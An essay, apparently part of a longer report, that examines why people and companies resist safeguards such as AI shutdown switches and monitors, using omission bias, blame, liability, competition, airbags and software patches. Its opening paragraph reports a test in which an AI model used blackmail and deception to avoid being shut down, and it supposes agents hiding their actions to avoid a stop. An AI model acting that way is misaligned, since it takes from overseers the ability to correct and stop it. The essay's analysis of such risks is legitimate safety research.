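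An AI shutdown switch could also change behaviour before anybody uses it. Customers who expected a shutdown might rush to finish their work and overload the system. More worryingly, an AI agent might act early or hide what it was doing to avoid being stopped. *The Indian Express* mentions research in which an Anthropic model would use blackmail and deception when something threatened its continued operation. That happened in a test, and an agent with a different task or training might not do the same. Still, the result is a reason not to give agents details of what will trigger a shutdown, and to test how they behave when they find out.

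Neither case shows how often emergency stops do more harm than good. People remember Chernobyl and the Chinese market because the safeguards failed so badly, while routine shutdowns that prevent accidents get little attention. But the cases do show that "it might make things worse" is a realistic objection that designers have to investigate.

### Failing later with a stronger system

A shutdown switch could work perfectly for years and still do harm in the long run. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argued in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that safety measures can increase the expected damage from AI. They compared AI development to a climb. If a climber is certain to fall eventually, equipment that lets them climb higher first makes the fall worse.

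One argument against a shutdown switch assumes that AI systems will eventually fail whatever people do, that a more powerful system will tend to do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions are true, it would be better for the failure to happen early.

Suppose that without a switch, an AI system will fail in three years and do $1bn of damage. With a switch, people keep that system under control, continue building stronger ones, and face a failure in ten years that would do $50bn of damage. If q is the chance that the switch or something learned in the meantime prevents the later failure, the expected damage with the switch is (1 − q) × $50bn. The switch therefore increases expected damage if q is below 98%.

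Some evidence supports the assumption that safety measures allow stronger systems. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 made an earlier release possible. But safety measures can also slow development, as they did when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July break-in. A shutdown switch might reassure a government enough to allow a more powerful system, or the government might use the switch to stop that system.

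Rejecting the assumption that failure is inevitable, as many people will want to do, isn't enough by itself, because the switch in the example would still need a 98% chance of avoiding the later failure to be worthwhile. Another reply is that a switch may limit the damage when a system fails, not just postpone the failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call this kind of reply mitigation and think it faces serious difficulties. In the example, the switch would have to reduce the later damage from $50bn to less than $1bn.

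The argument's weakest assumption is that an early failure would replace a later one. A climber who falls from a low ledge may stop climbing, but an AI industry that suffers a $1bn accident will probably carry on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it carries on and then has the $50bn failure anyway. The expected damage without the switch is then $1bn from the first accident plus $45bn from the later failure, or $46bn in total. The switch is therefore better if q is above 8%, rather than above 98%.

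Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne could reply that an early disaster would frighten people into stopping or changing course, and a bad enough one might. The break-in at Hugging Face led to new controls at OpenAI and several bills in Congress, but AI development continued and none of the bills had become law four months later. Going without a safeguard in the hope of a useful accident would also mean letting people suffer it, with no guarantee that anyone would learn the right lesson.

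Their argument does give governments a good reason not to assume that a shutdown switch required for today's systems would also make much stronger systems safe to release.

### Bad switches, any switch, and omission bias

Most of the strongest objections are to avoidable design flaws, such as a chip that stops when it misses a message, an official who can act without a judge's approval, a vague definition of an incident, or a switch that nobody has practised using. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) makes this kind of objection, arguing that it remains unclear who would use a switch, what it would stop and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer about who would use the switch than about when its use would be justified.

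Some objections apply to every shutdown switch. Any switch can be stolen or used by mistake, shutting down any widely used system will hurt someone, and no developer can turn off copies it doesn't control. The argument from delayed failure would also apply to any switch that worked well enough to encourage people to build stronger systems. These drawbacks count against a proposed switch, but they justify rejecting it only if they outweigh the harm it would prevent.

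One way to check for bias is to ask whether a critic would also want developers to lose their existing ability to stop their own servers. Thierer would not, since he accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut a system down. He objects to a government mandate, so he can consistently support the switches that companies have now and oppose the bill. Nvidia is consistent too, because its chips have no kill switch and it doesn't want them to have one. The *Washington Examiner* article claims that a switch would make people less safe overall. If that claim is wrong, the mistake is factual and need not involve omission bias.

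Paul's request for more study is harder to classify as omission bias. It resembles the reluctance of Ritov and Baron's students to vaccinate when they knew information was missing, even though they couldn't obtain it. But Congress could obtain some of the missing information, for example by having developers practise a shutdown and report what stopped working. Waiting for that would be reasonable if it took a few months and the results could change the bill. It would look more like omission bias if Paul still wanted to wait after learning that delay was expected to do more harm than acting.

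An objection to a shutdown switch depends on omission bias if it rejects the switch because it might cause a disaster, but accepts a larger risk of the same disaster without it. For example, an official might refuse to require a switch that had a 1% chance of stopping hospital software across the country, while accepting a 3% chance that an AI system with no switch would do the same. If the same patients were at risk either way, those patients would want the official to require the switch. None of the critics named here argues quite this way, but anyone who warns that a switch could cause a catastrophe, and never asks how likely the catastrophe is without one, could make this mistake.

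## Blame, liability and cost inside institutions

An official may refuse to require a shutdown switch to avoid blame, without being biased about the risks. If the switch stops hospital software by mistake, a committee will ask why the official required it, whereas if an AI system without a switch does the same damage, the committee will probably question the developer. The official can therefore be personally better off refusing, even while accepting every figure in favour of the switch. Managers and companies face similar incentives, so an institution can go without a worthwhile safeguard even if everyone in it judges the risks correctly.

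### Blame for false stops

The hypothetical shutdown mechanism described earlier saves its company $23m a year on average, but a manager might still not want it. Over three years, the manager would have to answer for about 18 false stops. The mechanism would have less than a 2% chance of preventing a disaster in that time, and if it did prevent one, people might not realise.

Suppose the manager cares only about their career. Each year, the mechanism reduces the chance of a disaster by 0.55 percentage points and causes six false stops. Installing it therefore helps the manager only if a disaster would hurt their career more than about 1,090 times as much as a false stop (6 divided by 0.55%). A disaster costs the company 5,000 times as much as a false stop, but the damage to the manager's career is limited because the company can dismiss them only once. If a false stop does even a thousandth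 as much damage to their career as a disaster would, the manager is better off leaving the mechanism out.

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked participants to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. The experiment varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decisions. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. If such a drug had moderate or high risks, accountable participants were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would prevent many more deaths than it caused.

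Accountability led these people to think about the problem in more complex ways, so it did not make them careless. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the results to a combination of loss aversion and a wish to avoid blame, so the experiment doesn't show what unbiased people would do. But it suggests that making managers more accountable for an AI monitor could make them less willing to install one, particularly if the company has never had one.

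### Letting the clock run out

People might also prefer omissions because others punish them less than actions. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, tested this with 225 people recruited online. One player, the owner, started with $1. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, the taker received 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so both did worse than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

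When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the time run out. When a third person could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker, 51% did. In a second experiment, with 186 people and the extra option of an even split, the possibility of punishment raised the share who let the time run out from 21% to 49%.

This strategy earned takers slightly more money. In the first experiment, third parties deducted an average of 20.8 cents from takers who took 90 cents and 14.4 cents from those who got 85 cents by letting the time run out. Letting the time run out therefore left takers with an average of 70.6 cents instead of 69.2, but it left the owner 10 cents worse off. In a follow-up, takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing it. Third parties punished that choice more than taking 90 cents, and the threat of punishment had no clear effect on how often takers made it.

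DeScioli and colleagues conclude that preferring omissions is a strategy, not a bias. Jonathan Baron, whose earlier work on omission bias they were challenging, disagreed in *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011). He pointed out that someone who lets a timer run out may be confused or slow, so takers who did this could have been hiding their intentions. He also noted that people show omission bias about vaccines, even though others are more likely to punish a failure to vaccinate. Even if the takers were being sensible, the third parties were more lenient towards an outcome that was worse for everyone.

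Baron's last point matters most for institutions, because a company may be responding sensibly to blame from journalists, customers or politicians who are themselves biased. His point about hidden intentions may also apply, because a company that never discusses a monitor looks less guilty than one that discusses it and rejects it.

The owners in the experiment rated the two selfish outcomes as about equally wrong. If the same is true of AI, a company that leaves out a monitor can expect some leniency from bystanders, but not from the people its system harms, who are the ones who sue.

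### The drug regulator's two errors

A drug regulator can approve a drug that harms people or delay one that would have helped them. Patients harmed by an approved drug can often be identified, while those who die waiting for a good one usually don't learn it would have saved them. A regulator deciding whether to require an AI shutdown switch would have the same problem, since false stops are easier to see than the disasters a switch prevents.

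*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates the effect with a story from Henry Miller, who led the review of genetically engineered human insulin at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

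That is one story from a critic of the agency. FEE, a free-market organisation, describes a study that tried to measure the problem. The FDA's usual trial standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, the study put the best figure at 27.9%, because patients with so little time left lose much more if the regulator rejects a drug that works. It also found that the FDA was sometimes slightly too lenient.

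Regulators can also come under pressure to approve drugs. When the consumer group Public Citizen surveyed FDA medical officers, 34 said the pressure to approve new drugs was greater than before 1995, and 12 named a total of 25 drugs they thought the agency had approved too fast. By then, Congress had started charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Taken together, the evidence from a critic of regulation and from a consumer group suggests that a regulator's caution depends on who is complaining, although each will tend to find the error it is looking for.

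Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that critics blame intelligence agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, and that this encourages symbolic changes instead of real ones. An AI company in the same position might install a monitor that it can describe in public but that rarely interrupts anyone.

Blame also discourages experiments. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that when two drugs have the same expected risk, a regulator should prefer the one whose risk is less certain, because the regulator can learn from experience and change its mind. They think the FDA does the opposite. Suppose a company can buy a familiar monitor worth $5m a year, or a new one that is equally likely to be worth $25m a year or to lose $15m a year. Both are worth $5m a year on average. But if the company tries the new monitor and switches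 back if the first year is bad, it can expect to gain $65m over five years instead of $25m. A manager who would take the blame for the bad year might still choose the familiar monitor.

### When looking makes a company liable

Early American internet law gave online services a reason not to check what their users posted. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, which had not reviewed a newsletter it carried, to a bookshop, and found it not liable for false statements it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court treated another service, Prodigy, as the publisher of an anonymous user's post accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy's content rules, moderators and software that screened for offensive words helped make it liable, although the software would not have caught a libel that contained no such words.

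Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One part keeps an online service from being treated as the publisher of what other people post, and another protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. A service that moderates can therefore miss some harmful posts and remove some harmless ones without becoming liable for either mistake.

Section 230 covers information from someone else, so it may not cover text an AI model writes. An AI company might therefore worry that a monitor will leave it in Prodigy's position, with a record of dangers it knew about and did not prevent.

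Some lawsuits make this worry realistic. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to get help. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), another family accuses OpenAI of failing to intervene although it was technically able to flag dangerous conversations.

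A flagged user may also harm other people. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 because of violent content. OpenAI had considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. If it had not been monitoring accounts, it might not have had to make that decision or defend it.

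The families mainly object that OpenAI did too little with what it knew or could have known, whereas the New York court treated Prodigy's moderation itself as a reason to hold it liable. A company that reads a clear warning and ignores it deserves little sympathy, but the case is harder when nobody read the warning. At Anthropic, people review only about one in every 2,000 transcripts that internal monitors flag. If an unreviewed transcript turned out to have preceded a disaster, a lawyer could say that Anthropic's own system had warned it, even though almost all such flags precede nothing serious.

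A monitor could therefore reduce harm and still increase what a company pays. Suppose that without a monitor, a company's AI system seriously injures ten people a year, each of whom has a 20% chance of winning $5m in court. The company expects to pay $10m. A monitor prevents six of the injuries, but the other four people can now show that it flagged the danger, which raises their chance of winning to 60%. The company now expects to pay $12m. (It would save money if their chance of winning stayed below 50%.)

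Measuring a system's errors can also create evidence for lawsuits. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care despite knowing that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the algorithm was only a guide and that people made the decisions. A company that tested its safety classifier thoroughly might worry that the false-alarm rate would be quoted in court.

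### Liability for having no safeguard

A company that leaves out a monitor can still be sued. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a suit alleging that a lack of safeguards worsened a man's delusions and led to his attempted suicide. Court decisions so far may offer little evidence about which kind of claim is stronger. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) covers an April ruling that let a case against OpenAI continue, but the judge was deciding whether two suits over the same deaths could run at once, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

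Older negligence law gives companies a reason to adopt safeguards before their rivals do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver and lost its cargo. Most tugboats had no receiver either, but the court still found the owner negligent because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this idea into a formula: someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. By that standard, leaving out the hypothetical shutdown mechanism would be negligent, since it costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent.

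Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight because courts may use them to decide what is reasonable. They also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of safety work can reduce a company's liability. But records can evidently also hurt a company if they show that it overlooked a danger.

If courts began to expect monitors, the company that injures ten people a year would have a good reason to install one. Suppose the lack of a monitor raised each victim's chance of winning in court from 20% to 50%. The company would then expect to pay $25m a year without a monitor and $12m with one. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise against a monitor while hardly any companies have one, then recommend it a few years later, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

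However, liability gives a company no reason to care about the part of a loss it can't pay. If the company considering the shutdown mechanism were worth only $4bn, a $10bn disaster would cost it $4bn and leave victims with the other $6bn. The mechanism would save the company $24m a year and cost it $34m, so the company would reject it even if certain to lose every lawsuit.

### Who pays and who gains

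A safeguard can also lose support because of how a company divides its budget. If the research division pays the $32m a year for false stops and running the shutdown mechanism, but the savings are credited to the whole company, the head of research has a reason to oppose the mechanism. A large computing bill, like the one for OpenAI's monitoring, adds to that reason if it comes out of researchers' allowance for experiments.

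When a safeguard stops an AI system by mistake, customers bear much of the loss. A developer that charges by use loses an hour's revenue if its model stops for an hour, but a customer may lose a day's work. The developer may therefore spend too little on preventing false stops, and customers have a reason to oppose a safeguard they would accept if false stops were rarer or the developer compensated them.

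In Hall's *Scientific American* article, Michael Vermeer of RAND says that companies have little incentive to use a shutdown switch because stopping a system has competitive and operational costs. A company bears those costs immediately but may never find out whether the danger was real. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School says in the same article that companies must decide in advance how they will respond. This would help with the incentive problem Vermeer describes, because a company can agree to strict rules more easily before it knows which product launch they will interrupt.

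Competition can stop a company from adopting a safeguard that it would like everyone to have. Suppose two companies are each considering a monitor that costs $3m a year to run. Each monitor saves each company $8m, because a disaster at one would damage public trust in the other. But if only one company has a monitor, it works more slowly than its rival and loses $12m of business to it. The table shows the first company's gain or loss compared with neither company having a monitor.

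| | Rival has a monitor | Rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| Company has a monitor | +$13m | −$7m |
| Company has none | +$20m | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company makes $7m more without a monitor. The rival's position is the same, so neither installs one and each misses out on $13m.

University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model of a similar race, developed by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, companies compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. As more companies join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. But if one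 company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too. These results hold within the model and depend on its assumption that being first is enormously valuable.

Reluctance may depend on people's tolerance for risk as well as their incentives. *The Risk of Caution* (Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants chose which research projects to fund. Most chose safer projects, even though their pay favoured those with a better chance of a large payoff. Participants who were more tolerant of risk in general were more likely to back a possible breakthrough. Managers may similarly keep avoiding a safeguard after their company starts rewarding them for using it.

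### Ten teams vote on a monitor

Even if nobody fears blame, lawsuits or competitors, a group can reject a monitor that would benefit most of its members. Suppose ten teams in a company vote on whether to install one. Four know they will each gain 5 points from it. Of the other six, two will gain 5 and four will lose 4 because of interruptions, but none of the six knows which group it will be in.

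| Teams | What each expects before the vote | What each would actually get |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | −1 | +5 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 |

Each uncertain team has a one-in-three chance of gaining 5 points and a two-in-three chance of losing 4, so it expects to lose 1 point. The teams reject the monitor by six votes to four, although six of the ten would have gained from it and the net gain across all teams would have been 14 points. All the teams have the probabilities right, and none is biased or even cautious.

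The example follows Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991), which tries to explain why governments reject economic reforms that would make most people better off. In the paper's version, 40% of people know they will gain 0.2 from a reform. Another 20% will also gain 0.2 and 40% will lose 0.2, but nobody in these two groups knows which one they are in. Each of them expects to lose about 0.067, so the reform fails. Fernandez and Rodrik think this fits the history of trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of businesses that later became its strongest defenders.

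Uncertainty can also help a proposal pass. Suppose one team knows it will gain 6 points from a different monitor. Of the other nine, two will gain 6 and seven will lose 1, but none knows which group it will be in, so each expects to gain slightly more than half a point. All ten vote in favour. A year later, seven teams know that they are losing and vote to remove the monitor, although the ten teams together still gain 11 points from it.

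Fernandez and Rodrik point out that only a decision to adopt a proposal is likely to be reversed. Members of a group that adopts it find out how it affects them and can vote again, while members of a group that rejects it learn nothing and have no reason to vote differently. Over the years, this favours having no monitor.

A trial would show every team how the monitor affected it, but the six uncertain teams might refuse the trial too. They can predict that six teams will vote to keep the monitor afterward, and that each uncertain team will probably be among the four losers. Sharing the gains would work better. If each of the six winners gave up 3 points and the four losers split those 18 points equally, every winner would keep 2 points and every loser would end up half a point ahead. All ten teams could then vote for the monitor without knowing whether they would be winners or losers.

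Few companies decide by a vote of their teams, and a chief executive who looked only at the total would install the monitor. The example is more realistic where several departments must agree before anything changes, or where a legislature decides and the people who would lose can't be identified in advance.

### Changing the incentives

A company can reduce the fear of blame by agreeing in advance on how many false stops are acceptable. If its board approves the shutdown mechanism expecting six false stops a year, the manager should not have to apologise for the first. Twelve in one year would be a good reason to investigate, since a true average of six would produce twelve or more in only about 2% of years. Tetlock and Mellers recommend something similar for intelligence agencies, using performance measures that both political parties accept.

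A legal safe harbour, which protects a company that meets certain conditions, would deal with companies' fear that monitoring creates evidence against them. Section 230's protection for good-faith removal is one model. A law could establish that an unread flag does not by itself prove that an AI company knew of a danger, provided the company ran a suitable monitor and reviewed the most serious flags promptly. A company that reviewed a serious flag and did nothing would get no protection, because otherwise the safe harbour would encourage companies to install monitors and ignore them.

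A safe harbour makes it harder for some injured people to win compensation. In the earlier example, a monitor prevents six injuries but four people are still hurt. If a law lowered their chance of winning from 60% to 20%, they would lose a combined $8m a year.

The United States dealt with a similar problem in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Lawsuits over side effects had led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines. Under the Act, people who believe a covered vaccine has injured them must generally apply to a federal compensation programme before suing the manufacturer. The programme doesn't require them to prove that anyone was at fault. A tax of 75 cents per dose, for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the programme.

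A fund for AI safeguards could pay customers who lose money or are injured because of a false stop. The hypothetical mechanism's six false stops a year cost $12m in total, so 1,000 customers could cover them by paying $12,000 each. Showing that a false stop caused a loss would often be easier than showing that a vaccine caused an illness, because the system would record the exact time of the stop. Customers might exaggerate their losses, though, and a developer that no longer paid for its mistakes would have less reason to prevent them. Charging developers according to how many false stops they cause would address the second problem.

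The fund could also cover injuries that a monitor failed to prevent, so that a safe harbour wouldn't leave victims with nothing. It would have to set limits for the largest disasters. US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and Kierans and colleagues note that the cap limits what victims can collect but doesn't limit how much harm an accident can do.

A requirement that applies equally to all rivals would solve the problem of the two companies that each do better without a monitor. If both have to install one, each gains $13m and neither loses business to the other. This may be why some AI companies ask for regulation they could follow voluntarily. Hall reports that in September 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. A requirement also protects managers, because nobody can blame them for installing what the law requires. But the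 blame for a false stop may then pass to the officials who wrote the rule, giving them the same reason to delay as the drug regulator.

The details of a requirement can put careful companies at a disadvantage, for example if officials punish companies for the incidents they report and never check those that report none. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five tests for any policy, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

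Foreign rivals are harder to include. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a mathematical model to study when two competing states could both show restraint. It finds that a state must be able to monitor its own AI industry before it can prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement. Even then, an agreement becomes harder to maintain as the states come to believe that artificial general intelligence is close, because less time remains to punish whoever breaks it.

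## Whether individuals and institutions hold back for the same reasons

A driver who wants to disconnect an airbag has no rivals to keep up with and no board to answer to, so competition and fear of blame explain little of the decision. A carmaker that leaves airbags out has to consider both competition and blame. The driver and the carmaker may look equally reluctant, but what would change their minds depends on why each is reluctant.

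| Explanation | Reluctance should weaken when | It should persist even when |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Going without the safeguard also takes an action | The safeguard is free and nobody is watching |
| Status quo bias | The safeguard is already in place | Keeping things as they are takes an action |
| Betrayal aversion | People choose for someone else, or the safeguard can fail only by missing dangers | Both options take an action |
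| Fear of blame | Nobody will find out who decided | The safeguard is free |
| Cost | The price falls, or somebody else pays | Nobody is watching |
| Failure to foresee the danger | News of the danger reaches the person deciding | The price stays the same |

Real cases rarely change only one of these factors at a time, but they can still rule out some explanations, particularly when there is evidence about both individuals and institutions.

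### Choosing for patients

In 2006 Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they imagine being responsible for someone else. They asked 2,399 people online about a flu with a 10% risk of death and a vaccine that prevented it but carried a 5% risk of death, according to Patient Care Online's *Making Theoretical Avian Flu Vaccine Choices*. A second scenario used the same odds for a slow-growing cancer and chemotherapy. Each person imagined one of four roles, including a medical director, whose job Scientific American describes as setting guidelines for many patients.

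| Imagined role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent choosing for a child | 57% | 72% |
| Medical director | 63% | 68% |
| Physician with one patient | 73% | 68% |

Anyone who understood the odds and still refused the vaccine must have considered a death from it more than twice as bad as a death from the flu. By that measure, 52% of people who imagined being patients gave vaccine deaths that much weight, compared with 27% of those who imagined being physicians.

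The difference fits betrayal aversion, which also weakened when Gershoff and Koehler had people choose for others. It fits less well with the idea that people refuse because they see causing harm as morally worse than allowing it, since a physician who kills a patient has more to feel guilty about than a patient who takes a risk alone. But people may also think a physician's job is to act.

Of the four roles, the medical director's is the most like that of a company deciding for all its customers. People in that role were less willing to vaccinate than those in the physician's role, perhaps because they pictured the results. A physician with one patient will probably kill nobody, while a director whose guidelines cover 1,000 patients can expect the vaccine to kill about 50 of them, even though the flu would have killed 100. A company that installs a shutdown mechanism for thousands of customers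 can be similarly sure of harming some. This comparison is only an inference, but if it holds, deciding on a large scale could bring back some of the reluctance that deciding for others removes.

People in the three responsible roles reported stronger emotions than the patients, and people with stronger emotions were slightly more likely to choose treatment. Strong emotion therefore doesn't always make people reluctant, although Gershoff and Koehler may be right that it does with airbags.

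These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues warn that this may have made them take the task less seriously and choose inaction more often than they would in real life.

Real doctors show a similar difference. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, 62.9% of US primary care physicians given a bird flu scenario chose the option with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 48.5% recommended it to a patient. With colon cancer, the figures were 37.8% and 24.5%. The safer treatment could have unpleasant side effects, so turning it down was not necessarily a mistake. Fear of blame could explain the gap, because recommending the option with more deaths might be hard to defend.

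The gap was smaller for surgeons. They recommended surgery 44.2% of the time and chose it for themselves 38.5% of the time, according to *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?*

Training doesn't remove the preference for inaction, however. *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005) reports an experiment in which 125 lung specialists read about imaginary patients. Some versions of the cases included the option of leaving things as they were by doing nothing. When a patient might have had a blood clot in the lung, 71% of the doctors chose the worse strategy if they had that option, compared with 53% if they didn't. For septic shock, the figures were 50% and 29%. In a third case, about tube feeding, the option made no clear difference.

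The specialists were answering a questionnaire, so their choices cost them nothing and no patient's family could sue them. Neither cost nor blame therefore explains the results well. Omission bias and status quo bias both explain them well, but the experiment can't separate the two. Only a quarter of the specialists invited took part, and they may not have been typical. Still, the experiment is good evidence that these biases can affect people's professional judgment.

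### Managers who overpay for control

Betrayal aversion can also persist in a business setting, where it sometimes leads to too much protection. In *When Betrayal Aversion Meets Loss Aversion*, Birnberg and Zhang (2012) studied how economic conditions affect people's choice of internal controls, the checks that stop employees from cheating a company. Aimone and colleagues note that the participants, who played managers, often paid more to prevent betrayal than it could have cost them.

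Suppose an employee could steal at most $100, and the manager, knowing this, pays $120 for a control that makes theft impossible. The manager ends up $20 worse off than if the employee had stolen the full amount, so neither cost nor failure to foresee the danger can explain the choice.

The participants were individuals playing a game, whereas a real company has accountants who might object to the $120. But the experiment shows that giving people a manager's role and a budget isn't enough to make them base their decisions on the figures.

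### Carmakers and drivers

Airbags allow a longer comparison, because carmakers first resisted installing them and some drivers later asked to switch them off. General Motors (GM) was the first company to offer them. It sold as many as 10,000 cars with frontal airbags in the mid-1970s, then ended the programme and blamed a lack of consumer interest, according to *Special Crash Investigations*, a history by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. If GM was right, it held back because its customers did. But they were considering an unfamiliar option at a particular price, so their lack of interest doesn't show that they disliked airbags themselves.

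The industry then fought rules that would have required airbags. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against airbags. One rule let companies install either airbags or automatic seat belts, and they planned to use the belts in about 99% of new cars. Omission bias can't explain that choice, because both options required installing something new. The much lower cost of the belts is enough to explain it.

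NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag only in 1991, so the carmakers of the 1970s weren't reacting to a record of deaths either. They may have foreseen the danger, but their preference for the cheaper device can be explained without betrayal aversion.

The resistance to airbags ended mostly because of law. From 1987, federal rules phased in automatic protection, either airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Chrysler had made driver airbags standard in its cars by 1990, before it had to. Airbags had saved an estimated 27,022 lives by July 2008. NHTSA attributes a little over 290 deaths to them, or about one for every 93 lives saved.

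Airbags saved roughly 240 drivers for each driver they killed, but only about 25 front-seat passengers for each one they killed. More than 90% of the passengers killed were children and infants, most of whom were unbelted or in rear-facing seats that put their heads close to the airbag. A parent who had to carry a baby in the front seat therefore had good reason to want the airbag off, even if airbags made most other people safer.

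When the government proposed letting owners install off switches, airbags had been blamed for 87 deaths, and about 7,000 owners had written to ask permission to disconnect theirs, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Air bag switch not for everyone*. Airbags had saved 2,620 people by November 1997, according to CNS Maryland's *Rush to switch off air bags worries safety experts* (1998), or about 30 for each of those deaths.

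The regulator received seven thousand letters, which is very few for a country with millions of airbags. In Koehler and Gershoff's experiment, more than two-thirds of people avoided an airbag that would have prevented about 100 deaths for each one it caused. If real drivers had felt as strongly as the participants and been as free to act, the regulator would have received far more letters.

But drivers weren't as free, because their airbags were already on and a garage couldn't legally disconnect one without the regulator's permission. From January 1998, NHTSA allowed dealers to install on-off switches, but an owner still had to apply and give an approved reason, such as a medical condition, a child who had to ride in front, or being unable to sit at least 10 inches from the driver's airbag. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many people disliked airbags. It is better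 evidence that many people will live with a safeguard that sometimes kills if it comes switched on and is hard to disable.

Demand later almost disappeared. The regulator received an average of 58 requests a year for airbag switches between 2015 and 2017, according to the Federal Register (2024), in a country with more than 200 million cars and light trucks. A switch cost about $140 to install, so the price probably deterred few people. The danger had also fallen, because carmakers had introduced airbags that stay folded or open gently when a child is in front. NHTSA has confirmed no child deaths from airbags in cars certified to that standard. Parents had also moved their children out of the front seat. In 1996, 78% thought it was safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an airbag, compared with 18% in 2002.

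An off switch for a passenger airbag creates its own risk, because people forget to turn the airbag back on. NHTSA assumes that switches are in the wrong position about 10% of the time when an adult rides in the front passenger seat. An engineer who turns off an AI monitor for one awkward task could make the same mistake, so a switch that turns the monitor back on after an hour would be safer than one that leaves it off.

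GM dropped airbags in the 1970s and was later reluctant to let customers turn them off. In January 1998, CNS Maryland reported that it had not authorised off switches for its cars. If betrayal aversion had driven GM, it would have welcomed the switches. Status quo bias fits both decisions, and so does fear of blame, since the Southeast Missourian says that carmakers and dealers worried about people borrowing a car without knowing that its airbag was off. GM may also simply have changed its mind, because airbags had proved their worth in the meantime.

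### Updates and patches

People who avoid software updates usually save no money by doing so, and nobody is likely to blame them. In *Betrayed by Updates* (2014), Kami Vaniea, Emilee Rader and Rick Wash interviewed ordinary Windows users and found that a bad experience with one update could lead someone to avoid later ones, including those that fixed security flaws. Some users disliked unexpected changes to a program, and others couldn't tell why they needed an update or whether it was worth the trouble.

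Despite the title, much of this isn't betrayal in the narrow sense, because an update that moves a familiar button annoys users without exposing them to the attack it was supposed to stop. The users react more like people who give up on a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. Their reaction may also be partly sensible, because people who can see the trouble an update causes but not the attacks it prevents have little other evidence to judge it by. An interview study can show that some people react this way, but not how common the reaction is.

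Companies' system administrators also put off updates, often to test them on a few machines first. Suppose a security patch has a 1% chance of crashing a company's computers, which would cost $5m, and three days of testing would catch nine in ten such faults. Testing then saves $45,000 on average. But if each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance that attackers exploit the unpatched flaw and do $10m of damage, waiting three days costs $30,000 on average, so testing is worthwhile. If the daily chance is 0.2%, waiting costs $60,000 and the company should install the patch at once.

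These figures are invented, but they suggest how to tell a careful administrator from a reluctant one. A careful administrator sets a date to install the patch and moves it up when attackers start using the flaw. Someone who has permanently turned off updates after one bad experience does neither. Rushing is also risky, and US officials attributed a November 2026 outage at the National Security Agency to patching.

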